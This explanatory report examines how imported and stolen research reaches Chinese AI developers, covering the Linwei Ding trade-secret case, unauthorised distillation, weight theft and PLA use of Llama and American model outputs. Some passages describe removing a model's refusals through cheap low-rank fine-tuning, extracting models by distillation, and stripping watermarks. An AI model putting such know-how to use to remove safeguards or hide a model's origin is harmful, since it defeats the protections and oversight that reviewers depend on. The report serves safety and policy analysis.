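# Imported and stolen research in Chinese AI development, and what it means for safety oversight

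## How foreign research reaches Chinese AI developers, and what safety oversight checks

Chinese AI developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba rely partly on foreign work to make large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Much of this work is publicly available, mostly as research papers but also as models whose owners have put them online. But American AI companies accuse several Chinese developers of training on answers collected from American models against the owners' terms, and US prosecutors have brought at least one case over stolen AI trade secrets.

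Safety evaluators check whether a model will help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it behaves as its developer intended. The model's origin matters to them because a model built on another may pick up abilities without the protections around them, and a developer that got its material improperly has a reason not to disclose the source.

### Four channels

Foreign research reaches Chinese AI developers mainly through published papers and open-weight models. A paper shares an idea, but an open-weight model provides much more, because its developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone can download, run and alter the model. The model usually comes with a licence that may set conditions, but a company that follows them is using the model with the owner's permission.

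A developer can also pay for access to a model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell this access through an API, a connection over which the customer's software sends a request and gets text back. The customer never receives the weights. A contract governs what the customer may do with the text, and sometimes where the customer may be located. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that the company does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. So a Beijing laboratory that got commercial access to Claude would break Anthropic's rules even if it never trained a model on the answers.

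Taking a model's outputs in breach of the provider's terms is a separate channel. The usual complaint is that a developer used false accounts or a reseller to collect answers in bulk, then trained its own model on them. This is unauthorised distillation, which accusers prefer to call "illicit" or "malicious". The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on it on 8 September 2026. The provider sends the answers voluntarily, but would have refused the customer if it had known who they were.

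Another route is outright theft of trade secrets or model weights. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, such as chip designs or unpublished training methods. Stealing one is a crime in the United States.

Older writing on Chinese technology transfer draws these lines differently. In *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hannas and Chang (2019) sorted the routes into legal, illegal and "extralegal". Their legal list includes conferences, joint research and purchases. Their illegal list groups breach of contract with espionage and hacking, which is too coarse for AI. A breach of contract normally leads to a civil suit or just a closed account, while stealing trade secrets can lead to prison. The illegal list also includes reverse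 engineering, which the US Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly does not treat as an improper way of learning a secret.

"Extralegal" is the more useful idea. Hannas and Chang use it for transfers that no outsider examines, so nobody can tell whether they are lawful. Their examples include transfers through professional associations, talent-recruitment programmes and the business parks that China set up for scholars returning from abroad. These channels mostly carry know-how. An engineer who changes employers is allowed to take her skills but not her old employer's files, and it is often hard for outsiders to tell whether she took only her skills.

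Some politicians call all of this research "stolen", a word that then covers even a graduate student reading a paper. "Imported" is too mild, because it makes trade-secret theft sound like ordinary trade. Mixing the channels together causes practical problems because each leaves different evidence and calls for a different remedy. Papers leave citations, while harvested outputs leave server logs, which the accuser holds and outsiders rarely see. A theft case can produce exhibits and a verdict. But no court can stop a rival from reading what a company chose to publish, so the company can only publish less.

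### "Introduce, digest, absorb, re-innovate"

Learning from foreign technology has been stated Chinese policy for decades. *The National Medium- and Long-Term Program for Science and Technology Development (2006-2020)*, issued by China's State Council in 2006, made "indigenous innovation" a guiding principle and included in it "re-innovation based on assimilation and absorption of imported technology". It also warned that a country which imports technology without absorbing it falls further behind, and that "core technologies cannot be purchased". The State Council's Chinese text set a target of cutting dependence on foreign technology below 30 per cent by 2020. Cheung (2014), in *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research, Development, and Acquisition Process*, described the strategy as four steps: introduce, digest, absorb, re-innovate. A firm or ministry obtains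 a technology, studies it until its engineers understand it, combines it with what domestic industry can already do, and produces its own version. Cheung was writing about weapons, where Western export bans had closed most lawful routes and spying filled part of the gap, whereas AI developers can often complete the first step by downloading the technology.

Accounts differ on how sinister this is. Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi, in their 2013 book *Chinese Industrial Espionage*, portrayed a state-sponsored system for acquiring foreign technology "by every means imaginable", though Munoz (2015), reviewing it for the CIA's journal, found the title misleading because so much of the book concerns open dealings. Hannas and Chang later judged that the main practices behind AI transfers "are not illegal" and that China's reputation as a copycat is "overstated". In *Managing the dual challenges of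 Chinese technology appropriation*, testimony to a congressional subcommittee that was otherwise a warning, Hannas (2023) said his team had come to "greatly admire" China's home-grown AI work. Others reply that late-developing economies commonly learn this way. Japan and South Korea built much of their postwar industry on licensed and reverse-engineered foreign designs, and Cao, Li and Sun (2018) called the indigenous-innovation strategy inevitable given China's stage of development. Borrowing now also runs in both directions. For *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research experimented on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models, training them with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek had published. A policy document from 2006 shows what the government wanted then, but it is weak evidence of what a particular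 laboratory such as DeepSeek did in 2024.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, traces the idea to Bucilua and colleagues, who in 2006 trained small models on data generated by larger ones, and to Hinton and colleagues, who in 2015 trained the student to match the teacher's full probability distribution. Developers routinely distill their own models because small models are cheaper to run. Anthropic calls the technique "widely used and legitimate" in the same announcement in which it accuses three Chinese laboratories of abusing it.

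A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. To distil a teacher model into a student model, a developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts and keeps the answers. For each token in those answers, the training program checks how much probability the student gave to the teacher's token. A formula called the loss turns the mismatch into a number, and the program adjusts the student's weights slightly to lower that number. It repeats this for the whole collection, usually several times.

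Which formula it uses depends on what the developer can see. If the teacher's probabilities are visible, the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, added up over every position t in the text:

L = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) ln [ p(v) / q(v) ]

Here p(v) is the probability the teacher gives to token v at that position, given the prompt and the text so far, and q(v) is the probability the student gives it. The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical. It grows fastest where the teacher gives a token high probability and the student gives it low probability.

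*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training models to use websites, points out that this formula needs two things from the teacher: its probabilities, and a shared tokenizer, the rule that cuts text into tokens. The strongest closed models usually provide neither. That leaves the text. The developer then uses the negative log-likelihood of the tokens the teacher actually wrote, y₁, y₂ and so on:

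L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ)

Kim and Rush (2016) developed this method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They trained a teacher model, had it translate the training set, and then trained a student model on those translations as though they were the correct ones. According to the methods paper *SODA* (2026), this is still the standard approach when the teacher is a closed model such as GPT-5 or Claude.

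One token is enough to show the difference. Say there are only three possible next tokens, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With the teacher's probabilities in view, the loss is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.39 − 0.14 − 0.07 ≈ 0.18 nats

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. If the probabilities are now hidden and the teacher happens to write the first token, the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92 nats.

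The larger number does not mean that the student is doing worse, because the two formulas measure different things. A single sampled token does not show how close the alternatives were in probability. Had the teacher written the third token, which it does one time in ten, the loss would have been −ln 0.2, about 1.61, and the program would have pushed the student towards that unlikely token. Over many samples these effects average out. The average text-only loss here is about 0.99, which is the divergence of 0.18 plus roughly 0.8 from the teacher's own randomness, which training the student cannot change. Lowering the average text-only loss therefore lowers the divergence too, so both methods move the student towards the teacher's probabilities, but the text-only method needs far more examples. This is one reason why people who allege unauthorised distillation put so much emphasis on the number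 of exchanges.

How much the student gains is less certain than the accusations suggest. Chi and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from public chatbot conversations and trained several open-weight models on them. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, scored the results. On held-out prompts from the same collection, plain imitation raised the smallest Qwen2.5 model's score from 45.8 to 47.5 and the largest's only from 50.0 to 50.6, while the teacher scored 51.7. The largest model got slightly worse on a different set of questions. Chi and colleagues then trained a second model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that the second model classified as the teacher's. This method also used only text, and it raised the largest student's score to 52.1, about level with the teacher's.

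The plain imitators reproduced more of the teacher's short word sequences than the better-scoring students did. Style seems to transfer more easily than skill, so a Chinese model's ChatGPT-like phrasing does not prove that it copied ChatGPT's abilities. However, the experiment used everyday chat prompts and students that could already follow instructions. It does not show what a developer could gain in coding or mathematics, particularly if it also obtained reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer.

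Distillation uses the same procedure whether or not it is authorised, and the lack of permission is what makes it an attack. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the hostile version in three phases: writing the queries, collecting the responses and training the copy. Its formula is the ordinary distillation loss. Evidence of the third phase is likely to be thin, because the company that owns the teacher model can see the queries and responses but has to infer the training, which happens on someone else's computers.

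### Two layers of safeguards

A commercial AI model is part of a larger system. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), treats the model as one component alongside the software that feeds it inputs and passes on its outputs. Developers put protections in both the model and this software.

Model-level safeguards are in the weights. The developer trains the model to refuse, say, a request for help with a nerve agent, and that tendency is copied along with the weights. System-level safeguards are everything the provider runs outside the model: filters that screen requests and answers, identity checks on customers, and monitoring of account activity over time. Monitoring can catch misuse that the model cannot detect. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless alone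 and becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

System-level safeguards, such as filters, stay with the provider. Someone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one gets the refusals trained into the model but not the filters. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, which may remove the refusals. Kiribuchi and colleagues include adversarial fine-tuning among the eleven kinds of attack in their guide. A research paper carries no safeguards unless it explains how to build them.

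A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs may not learn the teacher's safeguards, because the loss counts only the tokens in the training set. If a developer collects only coding problems and their solutions, the data contains almost no refusals, so training on it does not push the student towards refusing. The student may still have safeguards if its own developer trained some in, before or after the copying. Anthropic asserts that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". This reasoning makes the claim plausible, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the copying, and its announcement reports no test of a copied model. Other researchers have since tested copies in controlled experiments.

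Whether a developer obtained research legally is a separate question from whether the resulting model is safe. A hobbyist can lawfully download an open-weight model and remove its refusals in an afternoon. A stolen chip design may be very valuable but include nothing that determines how a model behaves. Ranking the channels by how wrongful they are therefore gives a different order from ranking them by how dangerous the resulting model is, and arguments about Chinese AI often switch between the two.

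### What a safety review needs

Reviewers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or a company need to know a model's provenance, the record of which data, models and research went into it. If a student model learned from a particular teacher model, the teacher's known weaknesses are the obvious first things to check. Provenance also affects how far to trust a good score, because a model trained on a teacher's answers to safety questions may have learned the wording of a refusal without learning when to refuse.

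Provenance is also the information most likely to be lost when a developer copies a model without authorisation. A developer can safely disclose that it used a lawfully downloaded model, but disclosing that it used a million answers obtained through false accounts would mean admitting to a breach of contract. The copied model's owner may have logs that would fill the gap, but it has its own reasons for deciding what to release, and the logs would not show how the answers were used in training.

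Safety oversight also requires test results with enough detail to interpret them, including which version was tested, which tools it had, and whether the filters were on. Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot refused 99 per cent of dangerous requests, but a filter blocked most of them. If the developer then releases the weights without the filter, that figure won't describe the model people download.

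Reviewers also need access to the model so they can check the developer's results themselves. An API lets them test only the whole service, so they often cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it. With the weights, they can tell the two apart and test how much effort it takes to remove the model's refusals. Open-weight Chinese models are easier to examine this way than most American models, because any laboratory with the hardware can start on the day of release. Even with complete access to a model, however, reviewers may learn very little from the weights about where it came from.

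Finally, oversight needs a named company or official who must answer the reviewer's questions and can fix the model or withdraw it. In China, a company offering generative AI to the public answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which reviews such services. This arrangement works while the company controls the service, but much less well once other people hold the weights. The developer can correct the next version but cannot recall copies already downloaded, and whoever strips the safeguards from a copy may be in another country and unknown to any regulator.

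## The Google trade-secret case and the question of stolen model weights

The best-documented case of AI research theft linked to China is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019 to work on its data centres. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions, but the theft convictions stand while Ding appeals.

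### What Ding copied

The files described the computers that Google uses to train AI. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the secrets into seven categories. Three cover the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google developed, the machines built around it, and the software that manages them. Two cover Google's machines and software for graphics processing units (GPUs), the more common AI chips, which Google buys from another company. The last two cover a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Together the files explain how to make thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. No category covers model weights, training data or safety methods.

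Ding's job gave him access to confidential material about these systems. He pasted text and screenshots from internal documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. He began on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The government counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors did not claim that all of it was secret. The Wire China, an online magazine, reported that 2,425 pages allegedly contained 105 separate trade secrets.

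Google's monitoring software missed these uploads. A member of its security team testified that pasting into Notes had removed details the software used to flag files, such as the author and the source folder. In early December 2023, Google noticed a separate upload of 66 files. Ding told an investigator that he was not leaving Google and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The investigator closed the matter. Google found the earlier uploads only at the end of that month, after someone outside the company reported that Ding had presented a start-up in Beijing.

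### Two start-ups and a talent programme

Ding's first Chinese employer was Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up working on ways to train AI while keeping the data private. Its head, Yuan Ye, spoke to him by video in May 2022, the month the uploads began, and in June offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800). Ding spent the following winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf, and he never told Google.

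In August 2022 Yuan asked whether Ding would tell Rongshu's software team about Moma, Google's internal network. Ding answered that the documents were confidential but "knowledge is not" once an employee has left. That is partly right, because a trade secret can stay protected even when an engineer only remembers it. In any case, Ding still worked at Google and had been uploading the documents for three months.

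Ding left Rongshu in 2023 and founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology to build software that splits a training job among thousands of chips. The company had two full-time employees and one part-timer. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, agreed to invest in return for 7 per cent of the company and put Ding on stage at its investor day that November. Prosecutors said he got into the programme partly by giving himself a reference from a fake email account in the name of a Google vice-president. A Zhisuan document from November described Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

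Around December 2023, Ding also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai. Chinese authorities use such programmes to attract researchers working abroad by offering salaries, research funds or laboratory space. In his application, he promised to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". A company memo from that month listed government agencies and universities as possible customers.

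### Why the espionage convictions fell

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft. By February 2025 they had raised the total to fourteen, with one theft count and one espionage count for each of seven categories of secret. For theft, they had to show that he took the secrets for the economic benefit of someone other than Google, knowing that this would injure Google. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that the crime would benefit a foreign government or one of its bodies or agents.

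His lawyers replied that he had kept notes on his own work, as engineers do, and that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). "He never used them, he never transferred them," one lawyer told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The jury took about three hours to convict him on every count. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official calling this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

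It lasted less than seven months, because the thefts in the indictment ended in April 2023, while the evidence of Ding's dealings with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. Judge Vince Chhabria told prosecutors that he could hardly infer what Ding intended in April from what Ding did in September or October. They answered that a jury could reasonably believe Ding had the plan from the start, and that he had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already courting state customers. Chhabria replied that they had never presented that download to the jury as a theft.

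On 20 August 2026 the judge acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. He wrote that the evidence did not suggest that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, only that by late 2023 Ding had formed an "intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

Chhabria had doubts about the prosecution from early on. In April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. But he did not think the theft case was weak. In June 2026 he rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, and then refused to order a new trial.

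On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026).

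### Whether anyone in China used the files

No public evidence shows that DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other Chinese AI laboratory received Google's files or used them to train a model. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone, or even opened them again after uploading them. The closest thing to a disclosure was a product demonstration video that Ding submitted when he applied to MiraclePlus. Logs show that an executive there watched it, and prosecutors said the product in it was Google's. A viewer might learn from such a video what the system does, but probably not how to build one.

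An expert witness, Steve Novak, testified that he found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate Google's system from the 105 documents. Novak was testifying for the defence, but a recruiter in China had once told Ding something similar. One company's technical department had told the recruiter that Google had built so much of its infrastructure itself, and integrated it so tightly, that Google's engineers might struggle to adapt elsewhere. Still, a rival could benefit without rebuilding the whole system. Knowing which of several designs Google chose might save months of failed attempts, and Ding could have passed that on in conversation without leaving an upload log.

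On 19 October 2026 the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company and three MiraclePlus affiliates (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant trade-secret theft, and it bars Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. The inclusion of MiraclePlus is odd, since prosecutors had told the jury that Ding deceived the company. The sanctions were an executive decision that followed the investigation of Ding, and the announcement, as reported, includes no new evidence that anyone used the files.

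Few other prosecutions closely resemble this one. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft after transferring more than 3,600 files from his employer, and the US Department of Justice announced a sentence of 46 months. The files concerned missile detection rather than AI. Gong is a dual citizen of the United States and China, and prosecutors said when they charged him that he had applied to Chinese talent programmes. In an older case closer in subject, Xiaolang Zhang, an Apple engineer who was about to join the Chinese carmaker XPeng, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing from Apple's self-driving car project.

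Recent criminal cases over Chinese AI more often concern hardware than stolen research. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions two cases about getting chips to China: charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports, and Taiwan's detention of an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation.

### Why testing a model would not reveal stolen infrastructure designs

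Suppose that a Chinese laboratory had used Google's designs. Safety evaluators testing its finished model would have no way to tell. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The data, the model's architecture and the training method determine what those operations are, while the chips and the software that manages them determine how fast they get done. The time needed is roughly

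T = C / (N × p × u)

Here C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, p the maximum number of operations each chip can do per second, and u the fraction of that peak the system achieves. A training run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, takes about 58 days if the chips spend most of their time waiting for data and u is 0.2. Better networking and scheduling that raised u to 0.4 would cut the run to 29 days and produce the same model, apart from small rounding differences.

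A laboratory could use the time it saved to train its model for longer and make it more capable, but evaluators could not tell whether the improvement came from stolen designs, more chips or better engineers. The evidence would be in source code, chip layouts and staff messages. The case against Ding came from access logs, seized devices and WeChat conversations, none of which could have been obtained by testing a model.

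This kind of theft affects safety only indirectly: a developer might build a powerful model sooner, giving regulators less time to prepare.

### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights is more serious because the thief gets the finished model. As far as is publicly known, no Chinese actor has stolen the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

Weights have leaked in other ways. Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on a public forum in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In early 2024 the French company Mistral said an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems that held OpenAI's models, according to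 the report, and the company's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

The absence of a confirmed Chinese case is only mildly reassuring, because a company might not know about a theft or might keep quiet about it. Google needed 19 months and a tip to find Ding's first uploads.

The usual starting point on the risk is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues published at the research organisation RAND in 2024. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff, exploiting software flaws and tampering with hardware. They also defined five levels of security by the attacker that each should stop:

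| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations, with budgets of up to $1 billion |

The threat from an employee like Ding falls at the third level. RAND's advice included keeping every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. RAND judged that companies could not yet reach the fifth level and expected them to need government help to do so.

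The size of the files helps defenders. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy that over an ordinary gigabit connection in a little over two hours. If the data centre limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, the theft takes more than eleven days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing. Anthropic adopted such limits in May 2025, as part of a stricter set of protections for its most capable model. The company said those protections were not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted it, which would include a determined Chinese intelligence service, the attacker that American officials worry about most.

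A Chinese developer may also have little reason to take the risk, since distillation needs no break-in.

### What a thief would get

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its capabilities, provided they have enough chips to run it and can work out its architecture. They also get the safeguards built into the model itself, including refusals that a distilled copy might lose.

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its refusals by training it on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat in 2023 for less than $200, using a single GPU. Afterwards the largest version, which has 70 billion weights, refused about 1 per cent of the requests in two sets of harmful prompts, and its general abilities were largely intact.

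It was cheap because they left the original weights alone and trained a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's large tables of weights, the altered model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192, W has about 67 million numbers. If B is 8 columns wide and A is 8 rows high, together they have about 131,000, or 0.2 per cent as many. Llama 2 is an old model, and a current one might resist more and would certainly need more hardware. But the cost would still be tiny compared with training such a model from scratch.

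Stolen model weights come with none of the system-level safeguards. Nobody monitors the thief's computers, so a user whose first dangerous request fails can try again as often as they like.

If a company sold a stolen model under a new name, the owner might recognise it from its answers. If the company published the weights, the owner could compare them directly with its own, since further training usually leaves most weights close to their original values. But an intelligence agency would probably keep the model to itself. CAISI and UK AISI then could not test it, and any safety results they had for the original might not apply to the stolen copy.

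## What Chinese papers, patents and government documents record

Chinese researchers, including some who work for the armed forces, have openly described using American AI models, and they often name the model they started from. Anyone who reads Chinese can look up their papers, so these are easier to check than an American company's accusation. Most English-language accounts come from Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation whose work on China focuses on security threats.

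### ChatBIT

The first case to get wide attention was ChatBIT, a chatbot based on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, and intended for military intelligence work. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on it for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, five months after its developers described it in a Chinese defence journal. Two of the six developers worked at the Academy of Military Sciences, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the others worked at two Beijing universities.

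*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a chatbot meant to help analysts with intelligence from public sources. The team built it because existing models made too many things up. They collected about 100,000 records of military dialogue online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, a model with 13 billion weights. ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and on three versions of ROUGE than Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot also derived from Llama.

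These measures count the words or short word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "The ship left port on Monday" and the chatbot writes "The ship left port on Tuesday", the chatbot has reproduced four of the reference's five pairs of neighbouring words. The answer scores 0.8 on one common version of ROUGE, even though the day is wrong. This makes the measures a poor test of whether a chatbot has stopped making things up. Training on military text would probably raise the score even if the chatbot made up just as much, because it teaches the model how such answers are phrased.

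Press coverage made ChatBIT sound stronger than this. Reuters wrote that it had outperformed models roughly 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. The figure comes from Vicuna's developers, who had compared Vicuna with the older ChatGPT and used GPT-4 as the judge. Beating Vicuna on word overlap does not show that ChatBIT is close to GPT-4 in capability.

Meta's terms prohibited using its models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use was unauthorised. But anyone can download the model, so Meta had no account to close and, as Pomfret and Pang noted, has few ways to enforce its terms. According to Tom's Hardware, Meta also called the model outdated and its use largely irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a Meta vice-president, called 100,000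 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most large models.

Pineau's comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had already trained the model on about a trillion tokens, and adapting a trained model normally takes far less data. She was probably right that so few conversations would add little new ability, though they could teach a model military vocabulary and the expected form of an answer.

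It isn't entirely clear which version of Llama the team used. Reuters named Llama 2 but gave the release date of the first LLaMA, and Zhang and colleagues wrote only "LLaMA-13B" in their abstract. If it was the first version, the team may have used the leaked weights.

Other Chinese defence researchers were experimenting with Llama. Sunny Cheung's 2024 study for Jamestown, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, described work on jamming enemy radar at the state aircraft maker AVIC. Llama 2 chose the general settings, and a second program, which learned by trial and error, made the moment-to-moment adjustments. In simulation, this raised the second program's reward, the score it was trained to maximise, by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at NORINCO, a state arms manufacturer, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Police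 researchers in the eastern province of Zhejiang studied similar models for summarising incident reports.

### Military papers that used American outputs

ChatBIT's developers started from Llama's weights, while other researchers used only the text that American models produced. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked the material and found about two dozen more military-linked cases.

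Not all of those papers involve American models. The review covers distillation in general, and many engineers use the technique simply to shrink a model so that it fits on a drone or a camera. Reuters did not say how many of the 80 used American outputs. The cases described in most detail divide like this:

| Institution | American material | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | GPT-3.5 outputs | Summarising computer code |
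| North University of China | Claude 3 Haiku outputs | Classifying text, with social media monitoring as a proposed use |
| Xidian University and a People's Armed Police laboratory | InstructGPT outputs | Improving a model's reasoning |
| National University of Defense Technology | None reported | Running an image model on drones |
| Academy of Military Sciences | None reported | Recognising targets in simulated naval operations |
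| China Electronics Technology Group | None reported | Identifying faces with street cameras |

The Unit 96941 study shows why a military organisation might want distillation. A programmer who asks ChatGPT to explain some code has to send the code to OpenAI, which an army will not want to do with its own software. You, Liu and colleagues (*Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation*, 2025) therefore collected sample summaries from GPT-3.5 and trained an open-source model on them. This model could run inside the unit's network without contacting OpenAI. The unit reported no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision.

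Reuters wrote that the unit had used GPT-3.5 to process "sensitive military source code". That claim seems inconsistent with the study's purpose, which was to avoid giving sensitive code to outsiders. The examples sent to OpenAI may well have been ordinary public code.

The idea was also American. Su and McMillan (2023) had already done this at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, with the same teacher model and for the same reason, in *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*. The English abstract of the PLA study follows theirs almost sentence by sentence, including the remark that many organisations find it unacceptable to send code to an untrusted third party. So the unit took its training data from OpenAI but probably got the method from a published paper that anyone may use.

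Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap Anthropic model, to write training examples for a text classifier. They proposed using the classifier to monitor social media and moderate content. Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, repeated to Reuters its warning that distilled models may lose the safeguards of the original models. That warning hardly applies to a classifier, which only labels text and doesn't answer dangerous requests. Any harm would come from how the authorities use the labels.

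Another of these papers came from Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. Sunny Cheung reports in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026) that the team had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answer each question eight times. People corrected the weaker answers, and the team then trained its own model on the results.

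Nothing published connects the drone and target-recognition studies, the most alarming to read about, to the outputs of American models. A team at the National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video with its communications cut. The Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on battlefield hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. In work like this, the teacher model is often a larger one that the same team trained.

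Cheung acknowledges that most of the public-security research appears to distil Chinese models. He adds that many of those models were partly distilled from Western ones. That may be true of some, but it is a much weaker link to Western models than when a paper names Claude as its source.

He also stretches some of his evidence. He cites a University of Science and Technology of China paper on "federated learning", in which several parties train a shared model together, as an example of researchers hiding a copied model's origins. According to its title and his own footnote, the paper is about one party secretly planting a harmful behaviour in the shared model. Distillation helps disguise that tampering, not where a model came from. Three other footnotes seem to be attached to the wrong papers.

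A better example is a study by researchers affiliated with the PLA's Cyberspace Force and its Information Engineering University, who worked on removing watermarks while keeping the teacher model's abilities. Watermarks are hidden patterns that let an owner recognise its model or a copy. If the method worked on commercial models, it would remove one of the few signs of origin that reviewers can look for. Chinese military researchers also worry about being copied. In January 2026, a team at the Army Engineering University proposed ways to mask what a model's public outputs reveal.

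### From 5,000 answers to a training set

In November 2026 Reuters published *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, a wider review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It describes distillation moving from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software that collects answers automatically and specialist workers who prepare them for training. A former Alibaba engineer said that a team pays once for an American model's answer to a hard question and can then reuse it in training as often as it likes.

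The review's best-documented example comes from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. About ten weeks later, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported in *O1 Replication Journey* that they had trained models on o1's answers. One team member was at New York University.

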